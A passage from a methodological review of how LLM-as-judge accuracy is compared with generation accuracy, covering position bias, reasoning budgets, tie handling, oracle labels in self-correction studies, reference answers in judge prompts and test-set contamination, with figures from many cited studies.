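Some verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same, because models can give different answers to identical prompts. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues controlled for this by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when the answers were swapped. They used 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer from an existing dataset. Repeating the prompt was enough to change about 9% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts. After the subtraction, swapping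 the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for each of the five current models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, two judges from 2024.

On exam questions with a single right answer, the order of the options makes little difference to strong models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the five options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. After the shuffle, six larger reasoning models went from right to wrong or the reverse on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, compared with 25% to 30% for two small ones.

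Ku attributes the small models' changes to random variation, because about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But a model that always favoured option A would show the same symmetry if right answers were spread evenly over the letters, since it would gain on some questions and lose on others. Better evidence for random variation is that the small models did not choose any letter significantly more often than the others, and that when they answered the same question five times, all five answers matched on only 35% and 45% of questions.

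### Why close pairs show more bias

A slot preference changes which candidate wins only if it is stronger than the judge's preference between the candidates. In Gondara and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek preferred the second slot by 0.33 points. If a judge with that slot preference favors one candidate by 1 point, it chooses that candidate in both orders, by 0.67 points when the candidate is first and by 1.33 when it is second. If the judge favors the candidate by only 0.2 points, it chooses whichever candidate is second, by 0.53 points when that is the favored candidate and by 0.13 when it is the other.

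Two good summaries of the same article may differ very little in quality, whereas a strong model usually has a clear preference for the right answer to an exam question. This would explain why flips are much more common in Zarei and colleagues' experiment than in Ku's. Lukassen and colleagues' results for typed decision models also fit this explanation. Across most of the biases they tested, including position, 30% of verdicts changed when the model had given its original choice a probability below 60%, compared with 3% when the probability was above 90%.

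Whether a pair is close depends on how clearly the judge can tell the candidates apart, so a question with one right answer can still produce a close pair. In *Reliability without Validity*, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Many of the judges found the JudgeBench questions hard, but the two most accurate on them, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench. The pairs in *Tampered ML* also have one intended answer, but the two proposals typically differ in only 2% of their text, and Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models solved easily. Opus 4.6 had almost no net slot preference on MT-Bench, yet its verdict changed with the order on almost half of the *Tampered ML* pairs.

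Similar wording is a poor measure of closeness in this sense. The summary pairs on which Zarei and colleagues' judges flipped had an average similarity of 0.876, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, while the pairs with consistent verdicts averaged 0.868. The difference is negligible, so dropping the most similar pairs would not remove the problem.

Position bias lowers judging accuracy more as the distractors get harder, and researchers may mistake the drop for a failure to recognise the right answer. Reporting accuracy and flip rates separately for easy and hard distractors makes it easier to tell the two apart.

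### Unequal room to reason

In many experiments, the model writes out a full solution when it generates an answer but gives only a one-word verdict when it judges. It then has to reach the verdict in a single step of computation, which makes the gap (judging accuracy minus generation accuracy) too negative. Letting the model reason only when it judges makes the gap too positive. Suppose a model generates the right answer 50% of the time without reasoning and 80% with it, and judges correctly 65% of the time without reasoning and 85% with it. The gap is 15 points if the model reasons in neither task and 5 points if it reasons in both, but −15 points if it reasons only when generating and 35 points if it reasons only when judging.

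| | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | +15 points | +35 points |
| Answer after reasoning | −15 points | +5 points |

The two matched comparisons both favour judging, but the usual mismatch reverses the sign.

The effect can be large even for strong models. On a recent 77-question law school test, switching off reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4's selection score from 98.7% to 90.9% and GPT-5's from 98.7% to 93.5%. On Ku's larger set, the losses were 2.5 and 3.4 points. In *Tampered ML*, more reasoning raised the accuracy of every model whose reasoning effort Ebadian and colleagues could adjust.

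Judging without an explanation might also bring back position bias. Lukassen and colleagues' text-writing judges briefly explained themselves before giving a verdict, and none of the current ones met the study's threshold for position bias. All eight typed decision models, which gave no explanation, met it, including two built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of those text-writing judges. But the decision models also differed in training and request format, so the missing explanation is only one possible cause.

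Token use can differ widely at the same effort setting. At "low" effort, Gemini and GPT models wrote about ten times as many tokens per verdict as Claude Opus 4.7 in Ebadian and colleagues' test. A single model may also use very different amounts for generating and judging, so researchers should record the tokens used on each side and plot both scores at several budgets. If a model reaches the same accuracy with fewer tokens when judging, it judges more efficiently but not more accurately than it generates.

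### Ties, scales and unreadable replies

A judge that may call two answers equal can avoid choosing, while a generator usually has to answer. Suppose a judge picks the right answer on 60 of 100 pairs, picks the wrong one on 20 and calls 20 equal. Its score is 60% if ties count as wrong, 70% if they get half a point and 75% if the researcher leaves them out. When one answer is known to be right, half a point is the neutral choice because a guess would score that on average. Leaving ties out inflates the judge's score relative to the generator's unless the generator may also say "I don't know" under the same rule.

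A tie option does not reliably remove position bias. When Zarei and colleagues added one to their basic prompt, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. Many judges rated a pair "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the tie option, but with the article first, its share of inconsistent verdicts still rose from 53% to 70%.

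When the judges could declare a tie and first analysed the summaries on separate criteria, such as fluency and informativeness, they gave 44% to 65% fewer inconsistent verdicts than when they judged by the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. But they called the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. The experiment had no human labels, so it is unclear whether the remaining choices were more accurate.

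**Rating scales.** Researchers can have a judge rate each answer separately and then select the one with the highest rating. A coarse scale understates how well the judge can select, because it produces many ties that researchers have to break at random. In Gondara and colleagues' experiment, rating answers "accept" or "reject" left the top rating tied for 77–78% of requests. A scale from 0 to 100 reduced this to 40–47%, but the judges mostly used multiples of five, and the scale was equivalent to one with only about 7 to 12 equally used levels.

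When DeepSeek rated answers as accept or reject, its top-rated answer matched GPT-4's 51% of the time. The match rate was 58% with a scale from 1 to 5 and 61% with a scale from 0 to 100, while random selection would have matched 36% of the time. The judge and the answers stayed the same, so a same-set comparison could find a much larger gap just by using a finer scale. However, GPT-4's ratings are an imperfect reference, and models trained on the answers selected with each scale did not reliably differ in quality. Where the judge's probabilities are available, ranking answers by the probability of "accept" avoids most ties.

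**Unreadable replies and length limits.** When a program can't find a verdict in the judge's reply, counting the reply as an error lowers the judging score, as it did with Jiang and colleagues' unreadable verdicts. Unreadable answers lower the generation score in the same way. Generation and judging should have the same number of retries, and researchers should report how many replies remained unreadable. A length limit can also cut off a reply before the verdict, especially if hidden reasoning counts towards the limit.

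Using the same length limit for generating and judging answers can damage the candidate answers. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an experiment in which a program limited DeepSeek to five tokens both for giving verdicts and for writing wrong answers in Turkish. Five tokens were enough for "A" or "B", but they reduced the wrong answers to fragments such as "Of course, here". About 12% of the supposedly wrong answers were copies of the right one, so in those cases the judge was choosing between identical answers.

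GLM-5.2, the judge most affected, picked the factual answer 84.5% of the time, which rose to 99% after Ballı gave the generator a separate limit of 300 tokens. The damaged answers had made the judge look weak in Turkish, and the result had held up in a sample ten times larger. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each source before calculating any scores.

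## Correct answers that leak into the judging side

In some experiments, information from the reference answers reaches a model when it judges but not when it generates. Its judging score then depends partly on that information, so the measured gap between judging and generating is too large.

Self-correction experiments have often let correct answers leak into the judging side. A model answers a question, and a program compares the answer with the reference. If the answer is wrong, the program prompts the model to review and revise it, and repeats this until the answer is right or the model runs out of attempts. The program is using oracle labels, which show whether the model's current answer is right, to decide which answers to revise and when to stop. The model never has to recognise its own mistakes, but researchers may credit the resulting rise in accuracy to its ability to do so.

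### Guessing with an oracle

Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject guesses at a question with five options, never repeats a guess, and stops when told a guess is right. Their chance of having found the answer is 20% after one guess, 40% after two and 100% after five. Open-ended questions show the same effect. If each attempt by a model has an independent 30% chance of being right, retrying until told the answer is right raises accuracy to 51% after two attempts and 66% after three, which are the model's Pass@K scores for K = 2 and K = 3.

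The oracle takes over the whole job of judging. Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability p, and it revises only the answers that its judge rejects. A revision fixes a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a right one with probability b. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − p) × TNR × f − p × (1 − TPR) × b.

If p is 70%, f is 30% and b is 50%, a judge with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 50% lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. An oracle has a TPR and TNR of 100%, so the second term disappears and accuracy rises by 9 points, even though the model is no better at revising.

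### The 2023 experiment

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much of the reported success of self-correction came from oracle labels, which reveal whether an answer is correct. Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used these labels to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues tested the same kind of self-correction with and without the labels on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete. The models answered school maths problems (GSM8K), five-option questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). They then criticised their answers and answered again, for up to two rounds.

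| Model and benchmark | Before revision | With oracle labels | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
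| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Guessing could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA. If the model had replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, two rounds would have fixed half of its errors and raised its accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the oracle. Guessing the same way would have raised GPT-4's accuracy to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached with the oracle.

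Without the labels, accuracy never rose. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and when it switched, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

Removing the oracle also made the prompt misleading for many answers. The prompt, adapted from RCI, told the model to "find problems with your answer". When an oracle is used, only wrong answers reach this prompt, so there is always a problem to find. Without the oracle, the model also received the prompt for its correct answers, which made up about three quarters of GPT-3.5's answers on CommonSenseQA. This may explain part of the drop to 38.1%.

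It is unlikely to explain everything, because Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 70B, including one that began, "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." Llama-2 still fell from 64.0% to 37.5% on CommonSenseQA after one round. GPT-4-Turbo's losses were often small, and with 200 questions per benchmark, one question accounts for half a point. For that model, there is stronger evidence that revision didn't help than that it did harm.

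### Equal numbers of answers and equally informative prompts

Revision also gives a model more chances to answer. One round took three calls to the model and two rounds took five, so comparing a revised answer with a single-call answer is unfair even without an oracle. A simple control is to use the same number of calls to generate independent answers and take a majority vote.

Huang and colleagues applied this control to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. They tested three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

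| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

With nine answers, debate scored 6.3 points higher than a single answer but 5.2 points lower than a vote. Having the copies criticize each other therefore helped less than counting their independent answers. For a loop with an oracle, the fair baseline is Pass@K with the same number of attempts, because Pass@K also uses the reference answers and a vote does not.

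The revision prompt can also contain instructions that the first prompt lacked. In one test of Self-Refine, a 2023 method, models wrote text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that they had to use all of them, but the feedback step then asked for the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, revision raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they asked for all the concepts at the start, coverage was 81.8% and revision lowered it to 75.1%, so the earlier gain came from the clearer instruction rather than from self-correction.

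### Which comparisons are fair?

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys self-correction research and classifies the comparisons in that research by the information available at each stage.

| Comparison | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic | Correction uses information that would be unavailable in practice | Stopping when the answer matches the reference |
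| Realistic but unfair | The first answer is weaker than it could have been | Using a search engine only for revision |
| Realistic and fair | The first answer is as good as the available resources allow | Running a program after the model has written it |

The search engine and the program both supply outside information, but the model could have searched before answering, while it could not have run a program that did not yet exist. An unfair comparison can still show that a complete system produces better answers than its rivals, but not that the model improved on its own best first attempt.

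By this standard, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which models successfully corrected themselves using only their own prompted feedback, except on tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

### Revision without labels in newer models

More recent models can gain from revision without an oracle. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on tasks including SAT problems (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula), BBEH (a set of hard reasoning problems) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. They counted how many answers each revision fixed and broke. An oracle would have kept every right answer, so the gain with one would have equalled the share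 of answers fixed.

| Model and task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Actual change | Change with an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9% | 0.0% | +17.9 points | +17.9 points |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5% | 2.1% | +30.4 points | +32.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 12.75% | 13.25% | −0.5 points | +12.75 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 15.0% | 8.5% | +6.5 points | +15.0 points |
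| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 10.6% | 9.3% | +1.2 points | +10.6 points |

The first two columns are shares of all questions. On SAT, an oracle would have added almost nothing, because the models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. A model can check a SAT solution by substituting its values into the formula, which is much easier than finding them. On the other two benchmarks, an oracle would have turned small gains or a slight loss into improvements of more than ten points.

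The gains on HLE are weak evidence of good judging. DeepSeek's first answers were right only 13.5% of the time, while guessing would score up to 20% because each question has at least five options. A model starting that low could improve by switching answers at random. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote or any other use of the same number of calls. Their results show that a second pass can help, especially when answers are easy to check, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

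### Using an oracle to separate detection from repair

An oracle can also be useful in experiments. To correct a mistake, a model must notice that its answer is wrong, find where the reasoning failed, and produce a better answer. If it fails at the first step, an experiment without an oracle can't test the other two.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) included an openly labelled oracle condition in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They tested eight open models on six benchmarks of maths, science and everyday knowledge. Each model wrote its reasoning as a series of separate steps. When the oracle rejected the final answer, the model had to identify the first faulty step. A program deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

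They then replaced the oracle with the model's own verdicts. In a third version, before trying again, the model also received its notes on what had gone wrong. The first column of gains below is calculated from their accuracy scores.

| Model | Oracle labels | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | +30.6 points | +1.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Llama-3 70B | +15.0 points | +3.0 points | +3.9 points |
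| Qwen2.5-32B | +14.6 points | +1.5 points | +3.7 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +18.5 points | +12.0 points | +22.2 points |
| All eight models | +20.5 points | +4.1 points | +6.1 points |

For most models, the gain nearly vanished without the oracle. But the large figures in the first column do not prove the models were good at repair, because they had up to ten attempts and three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. On GPQA's four-option science questions, Llama-3 8B rose from 21% to 67%. It would have reached about 96% if each wrong answer had been replaced with up to ten random guesses, even with repeats allowed.

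A comparison between two methods that share an oracle is more informative. Models made 34% more corrections when they wrote their reasoning in separate steps than when they wrote it continuously and had to quote the faulty passage. But the program could not use 27% of the attempts to locate an error in continuous reasoning, compared with 0.8% for separate steps, and each failure used up an attempt. Part of the advantage of separate steps may therefore have come from having more chances to pass the oracle's check.

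Samanta and colleagues also measured success per attempt, so the result does not depend on how many attempts each method had. With separate steps, a new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed if the model had cut its reasoning before the first real error, as identified by three Claude models. However, errors may be easier to locate in problems that are also easier to solve.

GPT-OSS-120B gained more from its own verdicts and notes than from the oracle, even though its verdicts could not have been better than the reference answers. Its first answers averaged about 530 tokens, while its checks used about 10,200 tokens per problem. The model probably solved many problems again while checking them, then passed the solutions on in its notes. The gain is real, but it reflects the extra reasoning as well as any skill at judging.

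### Reference answers in the judge's prompt

Showing the judge a reference answer leaks the correct answer more directly. The judge then decides whether two answers agree instead of whether one is right. This is fine when the judge is only used to mark generated answers, but not when its own ability is being tested.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured the difference with questions about business and finance, plus some maths and reasoning problems. Experts labelled 1,200 answers from six models as right or wrong. Five of those models then judged answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts (Cohen's κ) when choosing between a right and a wrong answer, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

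| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The human-written reference answer mattered most when the judge could not answer the question itself. An experiment that gave the judge this reference would make judging look much easier than generating, because the judge would have an answer that the generator lacked. Giving the generator the same reference would not make the comparison fair, because the generator could copy it, so the judge has to work without a reference.

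The judge's own answer contains no outside information, so it is not a leak. But it ties judging more closely to generation, because agreement with the experts rose on questions the judge had answered correctly and fell on those it had got wrong. Without any reference, all three judges in the table still agreed with the experts more than chance would predict on questions they had got wrong, so they could sometimes recognise a better answer than they could produce. The two answers in each pair came from different models and could differ greatly in quality, which may have made the choice easier.

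Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether the judges were responding to the reference's content or just to its expert style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the judges was 0.69 when they were given human references and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's answers, which experts had confirmed. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with human references edited to be wrong, so the judges were mainly using the correct answer itself.

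### Prompts and settings that reveal the labels

A judge can learn whether an answer is correct without seeing the reference. If a prompt says that an answer is wrong, and only wrong answers receive that prompt, the wording reveals the label just as an oracle would. This gives away the right answer to a yes-or-no question. On a five-option question, it rules out one option, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%.

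The prompt therefore has to be reworded when the oracle is removed. In their oracle condition, Samanta and colleagues told the model that its final answer was incorrect and that at least one step contained an error. When the model judged its own work, they told it only that its check had found the answer "likely incorrect", and they let it reply that no step was wrong. A test of judging alone should use the same neutral prompt for right and wrong answers.

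Labels can also leak through the researchers' choices. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on CommonSenseQA ranged from 74.5% to 83.5% across three feedback prompts and two rounds of revision, and averaged 80.8%. Huang and colleagues reported all six results. Someone who had used the test labels to pick the best prompt and stopping point would have reported 83.5%, even though no prompt contained a label. Researchers should choose prompts, acceptance thresholds and the number of rounds on separate questions, and put as much effort into the generation prompt as into the judging prompt.

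### When an oracle is legitimate

Kamoi and colleagues argue that experiments with oracle information cannot show whether self-correction works. They are right about claims that a model can correct itself unaided, but such experiments can still test narrower claims. Samanta and colleagues, for example, test whether a model can repair an answer after being told it is wrong. Comparisons of this kind should give every method the same oracle and the same number of attempts.

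An oracle can also provide an upper limit on a model's unaided performance. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives small models the true answer and tests whether they can use it to improve their reasoning. It argues that a model that fails with this help would also fail without it. This assumes that the extra information does not distract the model. Success with the answer does not show that the model could have found its mistake alone.

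Some sources of feedback look like oracles but are available in practice. A programmer can run tests on a model's code before using it, and a computer can check whether a proposed solution satisfies a logical formula. Researchers can fairly report the accuracy a system reaches with such checks, but the improvement should not count towards the model's judging score, because the checks detected the errors. If the tests used during revision also determine the final score, the system is again using the reference labels to decide when to stop revising.

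## Test questions seen in training

If a model's training data included a test question and its answer, the model can answer correctly without the ability the question is supposed to test. This contamination can raise both the generation score and the judging score, but not necessarily by the same amount, so it can shrink or widen the gap between them.

A model that remembers the answer to a test question can recite it when generating, and when judging can check whether the candidate answer matches it instead of verifying the candidate independently. A faint memory may be enough for judging but not for generating. For example, a model that can't produce the name "caesium" when given the symbol Cs may still judge it a better match for Cs than "cerium".

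Suppose a model scores 50% on generation and 70% on judging when every question is new to it. The table shows its scores if it has seen 60% of the questions. With full memorisation, it can recite almost every answer it has seen. With partial memorisation, it recognises those answers but can rarely recite them.

| | Generation, seen questions | Judging, seen questions | Generation, all questions | Judging, all questions | Gap |
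|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | – | – | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Full memorisation | 95% | 97% | 77% | 86.2% | +9.2 points |
| Partial memorisation | 55% | 95% | 53% | 85% | +32 points |

The model's skill on new questions is the same in all three rows. If the judging scores are balanced accuracies, correcting them for chance changes the gaps to −10, −4.6 and +17 points, so partial memorisation reverses the sign of the gap.

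Test questions seen in training can distort the comparison even when both skills are scored on the same set of answers. A model that half remembers an answer will get some attempts right and others wrong, and it can then pick a right one by recognizing it. Questions whose answers the model fully remembers can't affect the gap between generating and judging, because all its attempts are right.

### How much exposure recitation takes

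Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, measured how many copies of a test must be in a model's training data before it can reproduce the solutions. They trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about the same as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

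Even a single copy made almost all the models better at predicting the text of the reference solutions than an uncontaminated model with unlimited computing power would be, according to the trend that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted. With a few copies, the models had therefore stored information about the solutions that they could not yet write out. The experiment did not include judging, but a judge that had seen only a few copies might recognise answers that it can't produce.

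One wrong token can also derail the rest of a recited solution. With 316 copies in the training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A one-word verdict is much less exposed to this problem. Generating at a high temperature but judging at 0, as Jiang and colleagues did, may therefore weaken the effect of contamination on the generation score only.

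Current models are thousands of times larger and may need fewer copies, but contamination doesn't guarantee recitation in larger models either. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-7B on data that included six whole benchmarks, each repeated three times. The model averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% after training on clean examples alone.

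Accidental leaks usually include the answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching web-scale text, found benchmark questions in quizzes, blogs and research papers, and for a large majority of the contaminated entries, the text contained both the question and the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists overlaps between MATH and NuminaMath, a training set of maths problems, and between TruthfulQA and UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers used to teach models which answers to prefer. Published studies have used both MATH and TruthfulQA to measure the gap between generating and judging answers. Training on UltraFeedback could affect judging in particular, because it gives a model practice at comparing answers.

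### Invented facts, followed through training

Outsiders can't find out how often a commercial model saw a given fact, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They then fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. After every epoch, or pass through the sentences, they tested whether the models could state the facts and verify them, using questions that never appeared in training.

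In all four families and at both sizes, models could verify facts before they could state them. For a time, they verified facts well above chance while stating almost none of them, so guessing does not explain the gap at that stage. The gap narrowed as both scores approached their maximum, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, which developers use to track learning, could fall steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

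Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in larger models and in those with more training on the facts. This matters for contamination because a model usually trains on a lot of other text after training on a leaked question. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more training on fresh text diluted the effect of contamination. Later training could therefore turn full memorisation into partial memorisation and widen the gap.

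In another phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models then generated the new answer, but accepted both the new and old answers when verifying. If the old answer is the wrong candidate, a judge that always accepts both has a balanced accuracy of 50% even though it can generate the right answer, so the gap is strongly negative. The same could happen with a real benchmark if a fact changes and the old answer becomes a distractor.

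The early verification scores may partly reflect familiarity with the invented names. As a control, Davidson and colleagues asked about false pairings such as Hoibalbali and malaria, and the models' accuracy on these stayed close to its starting level. But each false pairing combined an invented name with a real one, so a model that accepted any pairing of two invented names would still have passed. The researchers avoided mismatched pairs of invented names because nothing determines whether an invented drug cures another invented disease, but they could have stated in the training sentences that it does not.

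### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

To test commercial models, Davidson and colleagues used real facts that probably receive different amounts of coverage online. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The wrong candidates were close to the truth, with index values off by up to 2%, basketball scores off by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers changed.

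The results followed a similar order to those in the experiment with invented facts. For the oldest and least covered events, models could neither state nor verify the answer. With more coverage, verification improved first and then generation caught up, earliest for the share index and never fully for the lottery. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy in verification was therefore 84%, or 68% after correction for chance, which is 18 points higher than its accuracy in generation.

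The table gives averages over the three kinds of fact at low reasoning effort. The last column is calculated from the published scores, with 50% as the chance level for judging.

| Model | Generation | Judging (balanced accuracy) | Raw gap | Gap corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | +28 points | +1 point |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | +33 points | −4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | +18 points | +1 point |
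| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | +31 points | −2 points |

Judging looks much easier than generation in the raw gaps, especially for smaller models, but nearly all of the average advantage disappears after the correction. Judging can still have an advantage on some basketball games, because the averages also include facts that the models hardly know and facts that they know well. On well-known facts, the corrected gap can be negative. For example, a model that scores 95% on both generation and judging has a corrected gap of −5 points. The evidence therefore supports an advantage for judging within a certain range of exposure, but not across all the facts in the test.

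Refusals also affected the comparison. The GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes declined to state an answer, but no model declined to verify one. GPT 5.4 nano, which is not in the table, stated almost no right answers and had a balanced accuracy of 39%. Some verdicts didn't come from memory. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one set of lottery numbers from 2002 on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate.

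Davidson and colleagues also tested models on songs from the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly popularity chart. Models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same chart position in a neighbouring week. This resembles how models accept old answers after an update, but the models could also have confused the dates.

Song and colleagues found almost no gap between generating and judging answers on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen those facts often enough in training for both skills to level off. Testing this explanation would require knowing how often each fact appeared in the training data.

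### From facts to reasoning problems

Each invented fact requires a single step of recall. A model can solve a maths problem it has never seen, and can check a proposed solution without remembering the answer. Contamination lets it recall the answer instead of doing that work, but the experiments with invented facts can't show whether judging or generating would benefit first.

Reading a fact in training is an ordinary way to learn it, whereas reading the solution to a maths problem lets a model skip the reasoning that the test measures. Davidson and colleagues controlled how often models saw facts, so their results are good evidence that exposure affects generation and judging scores differently, but they do not show how much leaked test questions have distorted the published gaps between those scores.

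Accidental leakage is much less orderly than this training. The models saw the same number of short, clear sentences about every fact, late in training. A leaked question may appear once or hundreds of times among unrelated text, and its distractors may appear with it. The wrong options can then be as familiar as the right one, so familiarity alone won't help a judge choose between them.

### Contamination in tests of judging

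Few experiments directly test how contamination changes judging scores. Earlier controlled studies mostly used classification or multiple-choice tests, which are close to selection, while Schaeffer and colleagues measured only generation. The estimates of how contamination affects generating and judging therefore come mostly from different models and questions.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident that is the nearest thing to a direct test on a judging benchmark. Liu and colleagues had trained two reward models on about 80,000 pairs of answers. The maintainers of RewardBench, a benchmark for such models, then told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. A language model had written those prompts, and the maintainers suspected that it had seen the benchmark's prompts in its own training. Liu and colleagues removed the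 overlapping pairs and trained the models again. The scores rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for one model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the other, though they should have fallen if contamination had inflated them.

This is only weak evidence that contamination is harmless to judging. The known overlap was in the prompts, so the models may not have seen the benchmark's answers or learned which ones are labeled as better. A change of half a point could also be random variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues suspect that the preference labels on many of the removed pairs differed from the benchmark's, which would explain why removing them helped.

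Many judging benchmarks reuse public questions, which models may have seen in training. *RewardBench* (2024) acknowledges that some models may have trained on two of its sources, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) takes its items from validation sets, which developers usually leave out of training, but this only reduces the risk. *RewardBench 2* used new human-written prompts for about 70% of its items, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. However, it also has three wrong answers per question instead of one and covers harder tasks, so the drop doesn't measure contamination.

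The evidence that judges rely on remembered answers is clearer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judges to mark answers against a reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On science questions, a randomly chosen wrong reference lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference in the prompt. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on these questions, so the problem varies widely between judges. On another dataset, accuracy barely fell when the wrong reference matched the judge's own answer. The experiment can't separate memory of a test question from general knowledge, but it suggests that judges compare candidate answers with answers they already have.

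Researchers could test this directly by adding questions to the training data in different numbers of copies, then measuring how well the model generates and judges answers to those questions. Some copies should contain only the question, others the answer as well, and others the full list of options with the right one marked.

### Comparing the controls

Invented facts give researchers the most control, because the model can't have seen them before and the researchers decide how often they appear in its training data. But researchers have to train the model on these facts, and they test recall rather than reasoning.

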